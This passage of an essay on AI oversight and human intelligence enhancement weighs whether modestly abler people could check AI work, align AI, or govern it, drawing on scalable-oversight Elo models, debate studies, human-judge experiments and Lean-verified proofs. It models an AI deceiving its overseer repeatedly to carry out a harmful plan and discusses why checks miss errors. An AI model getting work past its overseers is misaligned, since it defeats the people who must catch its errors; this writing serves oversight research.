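The fourth premise of the collapse argument is that human ability protects people from AI only if it nearly matches the AI's. Oversight is a good test of this premise because an overseer doesn't have to produce the work she judges, so she may be able to catch errors made by a far more capable system. If she can, a small gain in her ability might help her catch a few more.

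### When checking is easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A child can do the check without knowing how to find the numbers, and the check works just as well if a superhuman AI found them.

Other claims are about as hard to check as to produce. In the knapsack problems that volunteers attempted after taking stimulants, anyone can add up the weights of a proposed set of items and confirm that the total is within the limit. But confirming that no other set is worth more can mean solving the problem again. Similarly, an engineer can quickly see that a program passes its tests, but she may need days to satisfy herself that it does nothing harmful in situations the tests don't cover.

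Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, asks how well people could evaluate alignment research done by AI. He thinks people have a good record of judging science because they can use experiments and formal methods, such as mathematical proof. He calls work that allows neither "conceptual". An overseer would therefore have experimental, formal and conceptual work to check.

A mathematical proof can be checked formally, because fixed rules determine whether each step follows from earlier ones. People can test the predictions of experimental work, though they still have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. They can think and argue about conceptual work, such as philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and overall plans for making AI safe, but no later result settles who was right. Carlsmith considers the human record on conceptual work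 fairly weak, because disagreements last so long.

Overseers also lose a source of evidence when the author is an AI. A researcher who reads a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer. She has less reason to assume this of an AI, so she has to rely more on the work itself.

Carlsmith thinks people can start by evaluating AI research at the level of top human experts, rather than superhuman research. They could then use the systems that do that research well to help evaluate whatever comes next, which would leave a fairly small capability gap for people to bridge themselves.

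### What a small gain is worth at different gaps

Chess organisations use Elo ratings to convert a difference in skill into a chance of winning. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied the same formula to oversight. They treated it as a contest between an AI that tries to get something past its overseer and an overseer who tries to stop it:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

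Here p is the overseer's chance of success, and the gap is the AI's rating minus hers. If the ratings are equal, she succeeds half the time. If the AI is 400 points ahead, the odds are ten to one against her. Suppose she gains 50 points:

| AI's lead before the gain | Chance of success before | Chance after | Extra successes per 1,000 contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 71 |
| 100 | 36% | 43% | 69 |
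| 400 | 9% | 12% | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1 |

Fifty extra points always improve her odds by a third, because 10^(50/400) is 1.33, but if her odds were tiny, they remain tiny. The formula has no threshold at which human ability stops counting, so premise 4 is too strong if taken literally. It is close to the truth when the gap is 1,000 points but misleading when the gap is 100.

The benefit of a slightly abler overseer also depends on how often the AI has to succeed. Suppose the AI leads by 400 points and must deceive the overseer ten times in a row to carry out a harmful plan. If the ten contests are independent, she has a 61 per cent chance of catching it at least once, and 50 extra points raise this to 71 per cent. If the AI instead needs only one success in ten attempts, she must win all ten contests. Her chance of doing so is about one in 26 billion, and the extra points improve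 it to one in 2 billion, which is still negligible.

Nobody knows how many Elo points an IQ point is worth. Elo ratings depend on the contest, so a different contest would give different ratings. To find out, researchers would have to test many people's IQs, ask them all to check work from the same AI and measure how much more often the high scorers succeed. Their answer would apply only to that kind of work. The 50 points in the table therefore don't represent the gain from embryo selection or any other method.

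### Where extra ability pays

Engels and colleagues propose that the effect of general ability on performance at a task has three regions. Below some minimum, more ability makes no difference. For example, a slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game of chess. In the middle region, each increase in ability improves performance. Above some higher level, more ability stops helping, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

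Moderate enhancement can help an overseer only in the middle region, with work they can't check now but could check after enhancement. Multiplying 83 by 97 belongs in the top region for most adults, who can already check the answer. Carlsmith's example of a huge team of average online workers evaluating new string theory research probably belongs in the bottom region, where moderate enhancement wouldn't be enough. He doubts they could do it even if someone split the job into small tasks and AI systems debated the main points for them.

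Debate is meant to help a judge answer questions that would otherwise be too hard. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Researchers hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. Engels and colleagues tested debate with AI models as both debaters and judges. On three sets of questions, more capable models were better judges, while the debaters' ratings stayed about the same however capable they were. On a fourth set, the judge's ability made little difference either.

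That is encouraging for efforts to improve the judge, but the judges were AI models, and we can't tell whether the differences between them were larger or smaller than those between people.

In *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025) also conclude that a stronger judge matters more than a stronger debater. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4o. When GPT-4o defended the right answer and GPT-4 Turbo the wrong one, replacing a GPT-4 Turbo judge with GPT-4o raised accuracy from 67.5 to 74.4 per cent. But when the debaters swapped sides, the same replacement lowered accuracy from 60.3 to 57.4 per cent. Perhaps GPT-4o favours its own arguments, which would explain both results without any difference in ability. This experiment therefore adds little to the case for abler judges.

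### What limits human judges

Three recent experiments used people as judges. None compared judges of different intelligence, so they can't show directly what a few IQ points would add. But they give some idea of why the judges made mistakes.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants read factual claims about the disease and marked each as true or false. They then questioned AI advisers for three rounds and answered again. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In others, a single copy argued for an answer the researchers had picked at random.

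Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. With a single adviser, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent, because many judges changed their answers but the changes largely cancelled out. The adviser persuaded three-quarters of the judges who started out wrong when it argued for the right answer, and half of those who started out right when it argued for the wrong one.

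The judges could evidently tell good arguments from bad to some extent, but they deferred to a confident adviser far too often. They were also overconfident. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.335 after hearing one adviser and 0.231 after a debate, compared with 0.25 for someone who claimed 50 per cent confidence in every answer.

People from the same pool were 10 points more accurate when a second AI contradicted the first. Deference was therefore a large part of the problem, and reducing it did not require enhancing anyone. Even after a debate, the judges got three claims in ten wrong, and abler people might have got some of those right.

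Experts in another experiment deferred less but still missed most of the errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts then saw an AI's rating and reasons for each quality, and said how far they agreed. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the AI's ratings with wrong ones. The experts disagreed with an average of 44 per cent of the 26 planted errors that the researchers considered valid, and with 10 per cent of the AI's correct ratings.

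Inattention probably explains some of the misses. Each expert had 120 AI ratings to check, and they caught 29 per cent of those that were two points off on a five-point scale, compared with 55 per cent of those that were four points off. A stimulant might help with such lapses, though its effects on attention in healthy people are modest. Some of the misses may also have been differences of taste, since the experts had agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's ratings. Ignorance of the subject doesn't explain the misses, because the researchers had excluded any planted error that people could not verify from the video alone.

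The raters rarely changed their own ratings, revising 21 per cent after seeing a planted error and 17 per cent after seeing a correct rating. Having to give their own ratings before seeing the AI's may have made them less likely to defer to it, although the COVID-19 judges had also answered first and many still deferred.

One of the videos, a lesson on cell division, mistakenly placed the copying of DNA in an early stage of division instead of before it. All 12 experts accepted the explanation, and one mentioned not knowing enough to judge it. The AI caught the mistake, but any good biology student could have too, so the experts lacked a piece of knowledge that a few extra IQ points would not have supplied.

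In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) tested people in a field where experience seems to mislead. Companies run A/B tests by showing two versions of a web page to different visitors and counting which version produces more sales or sign-ups. Fifteen practitioners, each with at least two years' experience, looked at screenshots from 50 tests and predicted the winners. They were right 48.5 per cent of the time, about the same as chance, and did no better when they felt confident. A majority vote of all 15 got 24 of the 50 right.

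Yet they agreed with one another far more than chance would explain. If n people give opinions that correlate at ρ, their answers contain about as much evidence as this many independent opinions:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.54, the 15 practitioners were equivalent to 1.8 people who had reached their views separately.

Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. In an earlier contest, more than 200 practitioners predicted the results of eight tests, with a prize for anyone who got six right, and nobody won it. Bad feedback is more plausible. In one agency's library of past tests, 44 per cent of the declared winners came from tests without statistically significant results. Practitioners who learn from such records will all absorb much the same beliefs, which nobody has properly tested. A screenshot may also contain too little information to predict the result. In either case,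 cleverer practitioners would probably fail too.

Dooskin works for a company that sells AI predictions of A/B tests, and the company benefits if people seem bad at predicting the results. Fifty tests are also too few to rule out a little real skill. The finding that practitioners agree with each other is firmer, and it is a reason for caution about conceptual work on AI, where feedback is even scarcer. Experts may agree about an AI's plan for making its successors safe only because they have read the same books.

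### A mediocre mathematician and the Riemann hypothesis

Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem of oversight with a mediocre mathematician overseeing an AI that claims to have a novel proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They say people could not supply a correct proof to compare it with or foresee its risks.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who found a proof with Claude, released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any of them breaks the rules of logic. This requires no insight into prime numbers, just as the child needs none to multiply 83 by 97.

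A day later, volunteers announced in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had full confidence in the proof. They had put four questions to it:

| Question | Who or what answered it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory, who had vetted it in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library | Yes |
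| Does the code compile? | Computers run by dozens of people | Yes, without errors |
| Does the code prove exactly that statement? | Two independent comparison programs | Yes |
| Is every step valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers | Yes |

Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. It included a search of all 175,187 files for hidden assumptions and found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

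A mediocre mathematician who knew Lean could have run these checks and learned that the hypothesis is true. She would not have needed to match Claude, or even to follow the argument, so premise 4 is false for this kind of work. She might have needed a better computer. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in the year, his machine ran out of memory, a problem that more intelligence would not have solved. The company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores, though it is a little awkward for an overseer to borrow equipment from the organisation whose work he is checking.

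People still had to judge whether the formal statement was the right one. Buzzard, who had published the four questions eight days before the announcement, shows in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) how easily a formal statement can be wrong. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone writes this in Lean as a claim about all "natural numbers", the claim is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The checkers would reject any proof of that claim. But a similar slip could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and the checkers would accept a valid proof of the easy one.

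Experts have already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but other statements are harder to vet. In 2026 a company called Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. Extra ability might well help here, since few people have the mathematical skill to read those definitions.

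Avoiding other mistakes takes only care. According to Xena, 290 of the papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, but in about 38 of them the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question that had been open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could still assume that it did.

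Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, has a different reservation. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he writes that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't consider himself to know that a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Lean's authority is good enough for an overseer who only needs to know whether to rely on a theorem. But somebody still has to check Lean itself, because its kernel has had a bug that could have let false proofs through.

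Checking the proof by machine does not address Kim and colleagues' other worry, that people could not foresee the risks. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. A proof checker cannot settle this claim, which is partly open to experiment and partly conceptual. The mathematician would therefore have to rely on her own judgment, and any gain in her ability might matter more.

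### Reading at human speed

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no readable paper with the proof because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician who read the Lean version instead, spending ten seconds on each line, would need about 47,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work. If enhancement let her read each line in nine seconds, she would finish a little over two years sooner.

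AI shortened the job far more than that. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take a little over five weeks, though nobody would understand much at that speed. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument with help from three AI systems. The draft of 22 November was 265 pages and still relied on 13 statements that it did not prove.

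*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives figures showing how much faster AI can write proofs than people can read them. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, is about 500,000 lines long and took people about 20 working years to write. For the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026, the company's AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. At the Kepler team's speed, that would have taken 520 working years. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's output, since machine-written proofs can be padded. One AI-written proof about spheres in 24 dimensions shrank from 500,000 lines to 200,000 when its makers pruned it.

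OpenAI released 722 papers in October, and its models had worked for an average of three hours on each result. If a specialist needs a week to check one paper properly, checking them all would take about 15 working years. Lean can do much of that checking for the papers that come with complete code. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of them came with complete code.

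When overseers can't read everything, the share of errors they catch is roughly the share of the work they read multiplied by their chance of spotting an error in it. An overseer who is 400 points behind an AI and has time to read 1 per cent of its output catches about 0.09 per cent of the errors. With 50 more points, she catches 0.12 per cent. Her employer could get the same improvement by hiring about 30 per cent more reviewers of her original ability, without waiting for enhanced children to grow up.

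False alarms also use up time. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 pieces of work, of which 10 contain a serious error, and an overseer performs as well as the experts in the study by Dong and colleagues. She flags four or five of the bad ones and 99 of the good ones. Somebody then has to investigate more than 100 pieces to find those four or five errors. Serious errors may be rarer than this, and an overseer who hardly ever finds one may check less carefully.

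AI reviewers can read everything, and in the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges were about as accurate as people (69.8 per cent compared with 70.1). But adding more of them may not add much evidence. Dooskin used panels of AI judges to predict the A/B tests and found that 16 votes were worth only about two independent ones. Judges using different models and instructions agreed closely with one another, but much less with the real results. If one such reviewer misses a flaw, the other 15 may well miss it too.

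An overseer's ability has more effect when she uses it to create or improve a check that computers can repeat. People wrote Lean's checkers and vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed, and their work then applied to all 17 million lines of it. If a somewhat abler programmer finds and fixes a bug in a checker, the fix applies to every proof run through it afterwards, whereas a somewhat abler reader finds a few more errors in the pages she has time for.

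## Whether abler people could make AI safe, or govern it, before it outstrips them

An overseer has to cope with whatever an AI produces, so her job gets harder as the AI improves. But people who work on alignment in advance need only be able enough to solve that problem. If they work out how to make superhuman AI safe before it exists, or governments agree not to build it, nobody has to match its abilities. The fourth premise of the collapse argument is therefore false for both alignment and governance. It is still unclear how hard these jobs are, and whether a few extra IQ points would make success much more likely.

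### Knowing when a solution is right

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their case for enhancement on If Anyone Builds It. It has five steps:

1. Alignment is solvable in principle.
2. Today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from a false one.
3. They cannot pass the problem to an AI, because an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer.
4. They must succeed at the first attempt, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone.
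5. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might know when they were right.

They say their impression is that the problem is not fundamentally unsolvable. If they are wrong, abler people could at best prove that nobody should build such a system.

They cite the history of science as evidence that researchers can't recognise a solution. Besides the alchemists, they mention modern scientists, who cling to favourite theories until experiments refute them, and sometimes even afterwards.

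Suppose researchers produce 1,000 proposals for aligning a superintelligence, and one of them would work. Reviewers recognise the good one but also accept 10 per cent of the bad ones. They approve about 101 proposals, and anyone who picks one of these at random has about a 1 per cent chance of survival. If abler reviewers accept only 1 per cent of the bad ones, the chance rises to about 9 per cent, which is a large improvement but still too low to justify building a superintelligence.

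The claim that researchers must succeed the first time is more disputed. It assumes that they can learn little about a superintelligence from experiments on weaker systems. If they can learn a lot, they can correct many of their errors along the way, as other engineers do. The AI Futures Project's plan to have AI systems do much of the alignment research relies on this.

The hope that slightly superhuman people would know when they were right depends heavily on the example of Einstein. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mind can get a hard theory right without repeated correction, because Einstein worked out general relativity from a few hints in the data, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. But he also spent about thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Halpern and Dunn also reviewed experiments in which people of high ability were as biased towards their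 own side as everyone else. If bias does not shrink as ability rises within the human range, we need some reason to expect it to shrink just above it.

Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they want governments to explore several others. They trust enhanced people more than machines because such people would have ordinary human brains and emotions. They accept that a group of engineered geniuses might try to seize power, and would guard against this by starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and placing them in a well-designed institution.

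### Seven standard deviations or twenty points

Benson-Tilsen argues in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that aligning AI will probably require solving philosophical problems that nobody now alive could solve in the few decades available. A handful of people should already be six standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, so he aims for many people at seven, an IQ of 205. He would not go higher, because changing people more than necessary adds risk.

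He dismisses drugs, brain training and most other weak methods as "weaksauce". He likes good sleep and wants governments to eliminate lead poisoning, but neither would help much with the hardest problems, because neither raises the upper limit of human ability.

Most of the ablest people alive have never tried to solve alignment, though his target assumes that they have been unable to. His *HIA and X-risk part 2*, published in January 2026, lists ways enhancement might make AI more dangerous. One commenter pointed out that about 11 million people should have an IQ above 145, but almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. The mathematician Terence Tao, for instance, is not. Another commenter replied that 11 million is too high, because test-makers set the average of 100 using people in rich, healthy countries. A rough recalculation gave six or seven million.

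The commenter took this as evidence against enhancement, since intelligence evidently does little to make people choose the right problem. It also weakens the case for a threshold at seven standard deviations. If few of the most able people have worked on alignment, their failure to solve it is weak evidence of how much ability it requires.

A third commenter thought an average increase of 20 or 30 IQ points might make a significant difference to problems such as alignment. Our species is only about a quarter of a million years old and has probably just passed the minimum intelligence needed for technology. On this view, human intelligence is near the low end of a wide range, where each increase makes many more problems solvable.

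The two positions are closer than they look. If everyone on Earth gained 30 IQ points, the normal curve predicts that about 2,300 people would reach Benson-Tilsen's target of 205, compared with 0.01 today. For a 20-point gain, it predicts about 60. Nobody knows whether the curve holds that far out, but a large rise in the average would probably produce some people well beyond the present record. Most other people would only reach levels that millions already have, so their enhancement would be moderate.

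### Why a steep slope can look like a threshold

Benson-Tilsen gives a reason to expect sharply rising returns to ability in alignment research. He compares alignment to P versus NP, the problem of whether a computer can quickly find every answer it can quickly check. Researchers have proved that whole families of strategies cannot settle that problem, and anyone who doesn't know those results is likely to waste years on one of them. Someone working on alignment must likewise keep many constraints in mind at once, and missing a single one can ruin the work.

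If a solution must meet 20 constraints, and a researcher has an independent chance q of meeting each one, her chance of meeting all 20 is q²⁰.

| Chance of handling each constraint | Chance of a complete solution |
|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 1,250 |
| 75% | 1 in 320 |
| 80% | 1 in 87 |
| 90% | 1 in 8 |
| 95% | 1 in 3 |

The chance of success rises smoothly, with no threshold, from researchers at 70 per cent, who almost always fail, to those at 95 per cent, who often succeed. Even moving from 70 to 75 per cent makes success four times as likely. If 1,000 people work independently, that move raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 55 to 96 per cent, though they would still need to work out which of their 1,000 answers was right.

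Small gains would still have value if there were a real threshold, as long as nobody knew where it was. Suppose alignment requires at least one researcher with some minimum IQ, equally likely to be anywhere between 190 and 230. Raising the best researcher's IQ from 190 to 197 would then have a 7 in 40 chance of reaching that minimum. Benson-Tilsen's argument against weak methods therefore also depends on the claim that they would not improve the best researcher's ability at all, which is true of good sleep if she already sleeps well.

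### What the most able people achieve

The American Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 talented people since 1971. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, its researchers chose most of them at about age 12 using the SAT, a university entrance test. The SAT can separate the very able from the extremely able at that age because few children come near the top score, whereas ordinary school tests are too easy.

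Studies of gifted children have found no level beyond which more ability stops making a difference to later achievement, according to *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*. It says that such children can earn doctorates, patents and university tenure at two to eight times the general rate. *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test* cites 50 times the general rate for doctorates, presumably for a more select group. It also says special schooling may explain part of the difference, though gifted children seem to gain more from practice as well.

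The best evidence about research itself comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which each country enters with up to six school students. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced all 4,710 contestants from 1981 to 2000. Their average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematical publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. A score one standard deviation higher therefore corresponds to about a third more publications and 60 per cent more citations.

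The differences were larger for exceptional achievements. Gold medallists were 50 times as likely as people with doctorates from ten leading departments to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) found that one in 56 gold medallists had won at least one of 126 scientific prizes, compared with roughly one in 150 silver medallists and one in 862 graduates of Caltech, the most successful university in the comparison.

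These results count against the idea that ability stops mattering once a researcher is clever enough, but they don't show what raising a person's IQ would do. Nobody measured the contestants' IQs, and Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean whatever mixture of innate ability and practice produces a high score. Medals may also help people get into good universities, and the 2024 paper leaves open whether competing itself improves later careers.

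Opportunity made as much difference as a large gap in talent. Olympiad contestants from low-income countries later produced 34 per cent fewer publications than contestants from rich countries with the same score, which is about the difference that scoring 13 points lower would predict. Agarwal and Gaule calculate that if contestants from poorer countries published at the rich-country rate, the whole group's output would rise by 10 per cent. Some of those contestants may have preferred other careers, but scholarships could help the rest without enhancing anyone.

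Prizes overstate how much greater ability benefits the world, because they reward people for being better than their rivals. If every mathematician became twice as productive, the Fields Medal committee would give out the same number of medals. Publications are a better measure, but they come from thousands of problems of varying difficulty. A slightly abler mathematician can solve slightly more of these problems, even if each one can be solved only by people above a certain level of ability. So total output can rise smoothly with ability while a single problem, such as alignment, remains out of reach for everyone.

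### Counting the extra people

If a few very able people matter most, the value of enhancement depends on how many more of them it would produce. Suppose embryo selection adds 7 IQ points, roughly the gain from choosing among ten embryos. Among people born this way, the share with an IQ above 145 rises about 4.2-fold, from 0.135 to 0.565 per cent. But if they make up only one person in a hundred, the total number of people above 145 rises by about 3 per cent.

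| IQ | Expected among 8 billion people now | If a random 1% gained 7 points | If everyone gained 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 and above | 10.8 million | 11.1 million | 45 million |
| 160 and above | 253,000 | 267,000 | 1.6 million |
| 175 and above | 2,300 | 2,500 | 23,000 |
| 205 and above | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.26 |

The bottom row is Benson-Tilsen's target. Even if everyone gained 7 points, the curve would predict only about a one in four chance that even one such person existed. With 1 per cent take-up, the highest IQ in the world would probably not change, because the ablest of the 80 million selected people would score about 191 and the ablest of the others about 195.

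A more realistic gain of 2 points would raise the number of people above 145 by about 50 per cent in the selected group and by 0.5 per cent overall.

These totals depend on who uses the method. If the 1 per cent would have averaged 115 without selection, with the usual spread around that average, they would have included about a sixth of all people above 145. Seven extra points would then raise the number of people above 145 worldwide by about 30 per cent instead of 3. Early embryo-selection customers from the technology industry may well fit this description. But selected people would make up 1 per cent of the population only after decades of births.

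Recruitment could have a larger effect than enhancement, and much sooner. Suppose one in 10,000 people with IQs above 145, or about 1,100 people, works on alignment. Random selection at 1 per cent take-up would eventually add about 35 more, if the additional people chose alignment at the same rate. Persuading one more person in every 10,000 to work on it would add another 1,100.

### Would a cleverer world govern AI better?

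The case for expecting better government starts from a general argument about enhancement. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) note that many people think raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, but would also object to lowering it. These people must believe that the present level is better than any slightly higher or lower one. Few of the many possible levels can meet that condition, so Bostrom and Ord say the objectors should explain why the present level does. Without an explanation, we should suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

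Some reasons for leaving a trait as it is would be good enough. For example, evolution has probably given people hearts of about the right size for their bodies. Bostrom and Ord reply that intelligence is different, because food is now plentiful enough to feed a larger brain and surgeons can deliver babies with larger heads. The cost of change might also be a good reason to leave things alone, as it may be for American weights and measures.

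They deal with that drawback in a second thought experiment. A poison enters the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, so doctors give people a permanent gene therapy that exactly makes up for the damage. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than before unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this. If the higher level of intelligence is good in that case, it is hard to see why reaching it directly would be bad.

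Bostrom and Ord note that the reversal test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wider range is more likely to include a point past which further increases make things worse. The test therefore supports moderate enhancement better than radical enhancement, but it doesn't show how much good a small increase would do.

Benson-Tilsen applies the same test to AI on tsvibt. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the safest, so greater intelligence would probably reduce the risk. But someone who thinks clever people are the source of the danger can reject his first premise, because a less able population might never have built advanced AI. That person doesn't think raising and lowering intelligence would both be bad, so the test doesn't apply to their view.

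Experiments give more direct evidence about cooperation, which any treaty on AI would need. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos divided British university students into groups with higher and lower scores on a reasoning test, without telling them why. In one experiment, pairs of students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. Each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12.

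After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner, so players could expect three more on average. A player who defected against a cooperator gained 2 points immediately, but lost 23 points in every later round if the partner stopped cooperating, or 69 on average. Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first. As they played with new partners, the higher-scoring group's rate rose to between 80 and 90 per cent, while the other group's stayed at about 40.

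Most of the difference came from small lapses. Players in the lower-scoring group more often defected just after both players had cooperated, and their partners then defected too. In games where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, both groups kept to it about equally well. The higher-scoring students' advantage seems to have been in sticking to a profitable rule when tempted to break it, rather than in generosity.

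The advantage largely disappeared when Proto and colleagues reduced the chance of another round to 50 per cent. Cooperation was then low in both groups, apart from one session. Greater ability alone might likewise fail to make an AI agreement hold, because a country that secretly built a superintelligence might never need its rivals' cooperation again. Inspections that expose cheating early would give countries more reason to preserve future cooperation, and abler negotiators might then do better.

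Enhanced people would also have to deal with everyone else. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) compared groups separated by ability with mixed groups in a German experiment with 214 people. Mixed groups cooperated more and earned more overall. The less able players learned to cooperate from the others and did much better than in groups of their own. The more able did slightly worse and were slower to forgive a partner who had defected. If this carries over to politics, a few abler people could improve the conduct of those around them.

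Abler people may cooperate better with others if nobody knows who they are. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. The more able players trusted their partners less when they knew those partners were less able. People whose parents openly chose them for intelligence might have the same difficulty, both in trusting others and in being trusted.

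These experiments compared people who already differed in ability and did not enhance anyone. The differences were usually much larger than the few points that embryo selection offers. Participants also played a game with simple rules and quick results, whereas diplomats must persuade voters and allies and may wait years to learn whether another country has cheated.

### Would abler people speed up dangerous AI?

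Extra ability would also help the people who build AI. OpenAI's founding team included three former Olympiad contestants, according to Agarwal and colleagues. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* summarises Bostrom's view, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), that biological enhancement might produce a weak form of superintelligence by itself and might also speed up AI progress.

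Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away, a solution to alignment is 30 years away and an effective treaty is 18 years away. Abler researchers then make all technical work 25 per cent faster. AI now arrives in 16 years and alignment in 24, which is still too late. The treaty still takes 18 years, because legislators need time to understand the danger and negotiate, so it comes two years after the AI instead of two years before.

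In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists several reasons to fear an outcome like this, though he says he doesn't believe many of them as stated. He expects enhancement to speed up basic AI research most, because that research depends on difficult new ideas. It is also hard to regulate, because people can do it on ordinary computers. Large training runs depend less on new ideas but offer money and status, and companies might recruit enhanced people before anyone else does.

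One item on his list is a particular problem for moderate enhancement. AI developers can divide their work into many experiments and combine what succeeds, so they can use large numbers of fairly clever people. Alignment may instead need a few extraordinary people who can keep the whole problem in mind. If so, a small rise in ability across the population would help AI developers more than alignment researchers.

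His main reply, in the first part of the essay, is that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones. Cutting a patient open takes only a knife, but helping the patient also requires knowing where to cut and what to do afterwards. AI developers can try again after each failure, but people with only one attempt to align a superintelligence have to get it right by thinking. Bostrom similarly argued that enhancement should help most with problems that demand foresight.

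This reply and the objection both start from the fact that alignment offers little chance to learn by trial and error. In one essay, Benson-Tilsen infers that intelligence is especially valuable for alignment. In the other, he considers the possibility that patience, humility and wisdom matter more, so that IQ would help alignment less than it helps AI development. Nobody has measured which of the two a higher IQ would help more, so we do not know whether a small rise in IQ would reduce the danger or increase it.

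Benson-Tilsen also hopes that abler developers would see the danger sooner and stop. People find it easy to ignore remote, abstract risks, and understanding a risk better can make it feel close. In his example, we can't see HIV, but we know enough to pull our arm away from a needle that has just pricked someone who has it. But most of the millions of people with IQs above 145 have not changed careers, and clever people are good at defending what they already want to believe.

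*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that abundance might weaken the reasons for building AI, and that abler people could design better treaties, professional rules and social norms. If human scientists were curing diseases quickly, voters would have less reason to accept dangerous AI for the sake of faster cures. But that would take far more scientists than moderate enhancement could supply, and they would have to compete with AI systems that are already cheap and improving fast.

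Benson-Tilsen's last reply is that a society which reliably turns extra ability into danger has a deeper fault, and that people will need ability to repair it. That may be true, but the damage could still come before the repair.

Because the gains are small, the harm is limited as well as the benefit. Embryo selection at 1 per cent take-up would give AI companies about 3 per cent more people with IQs above 145 to recruit from, in about twenty years. If that is too little and too late to solve alignment, it would not speed up AI very much either.

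### What AI would leave for people to do

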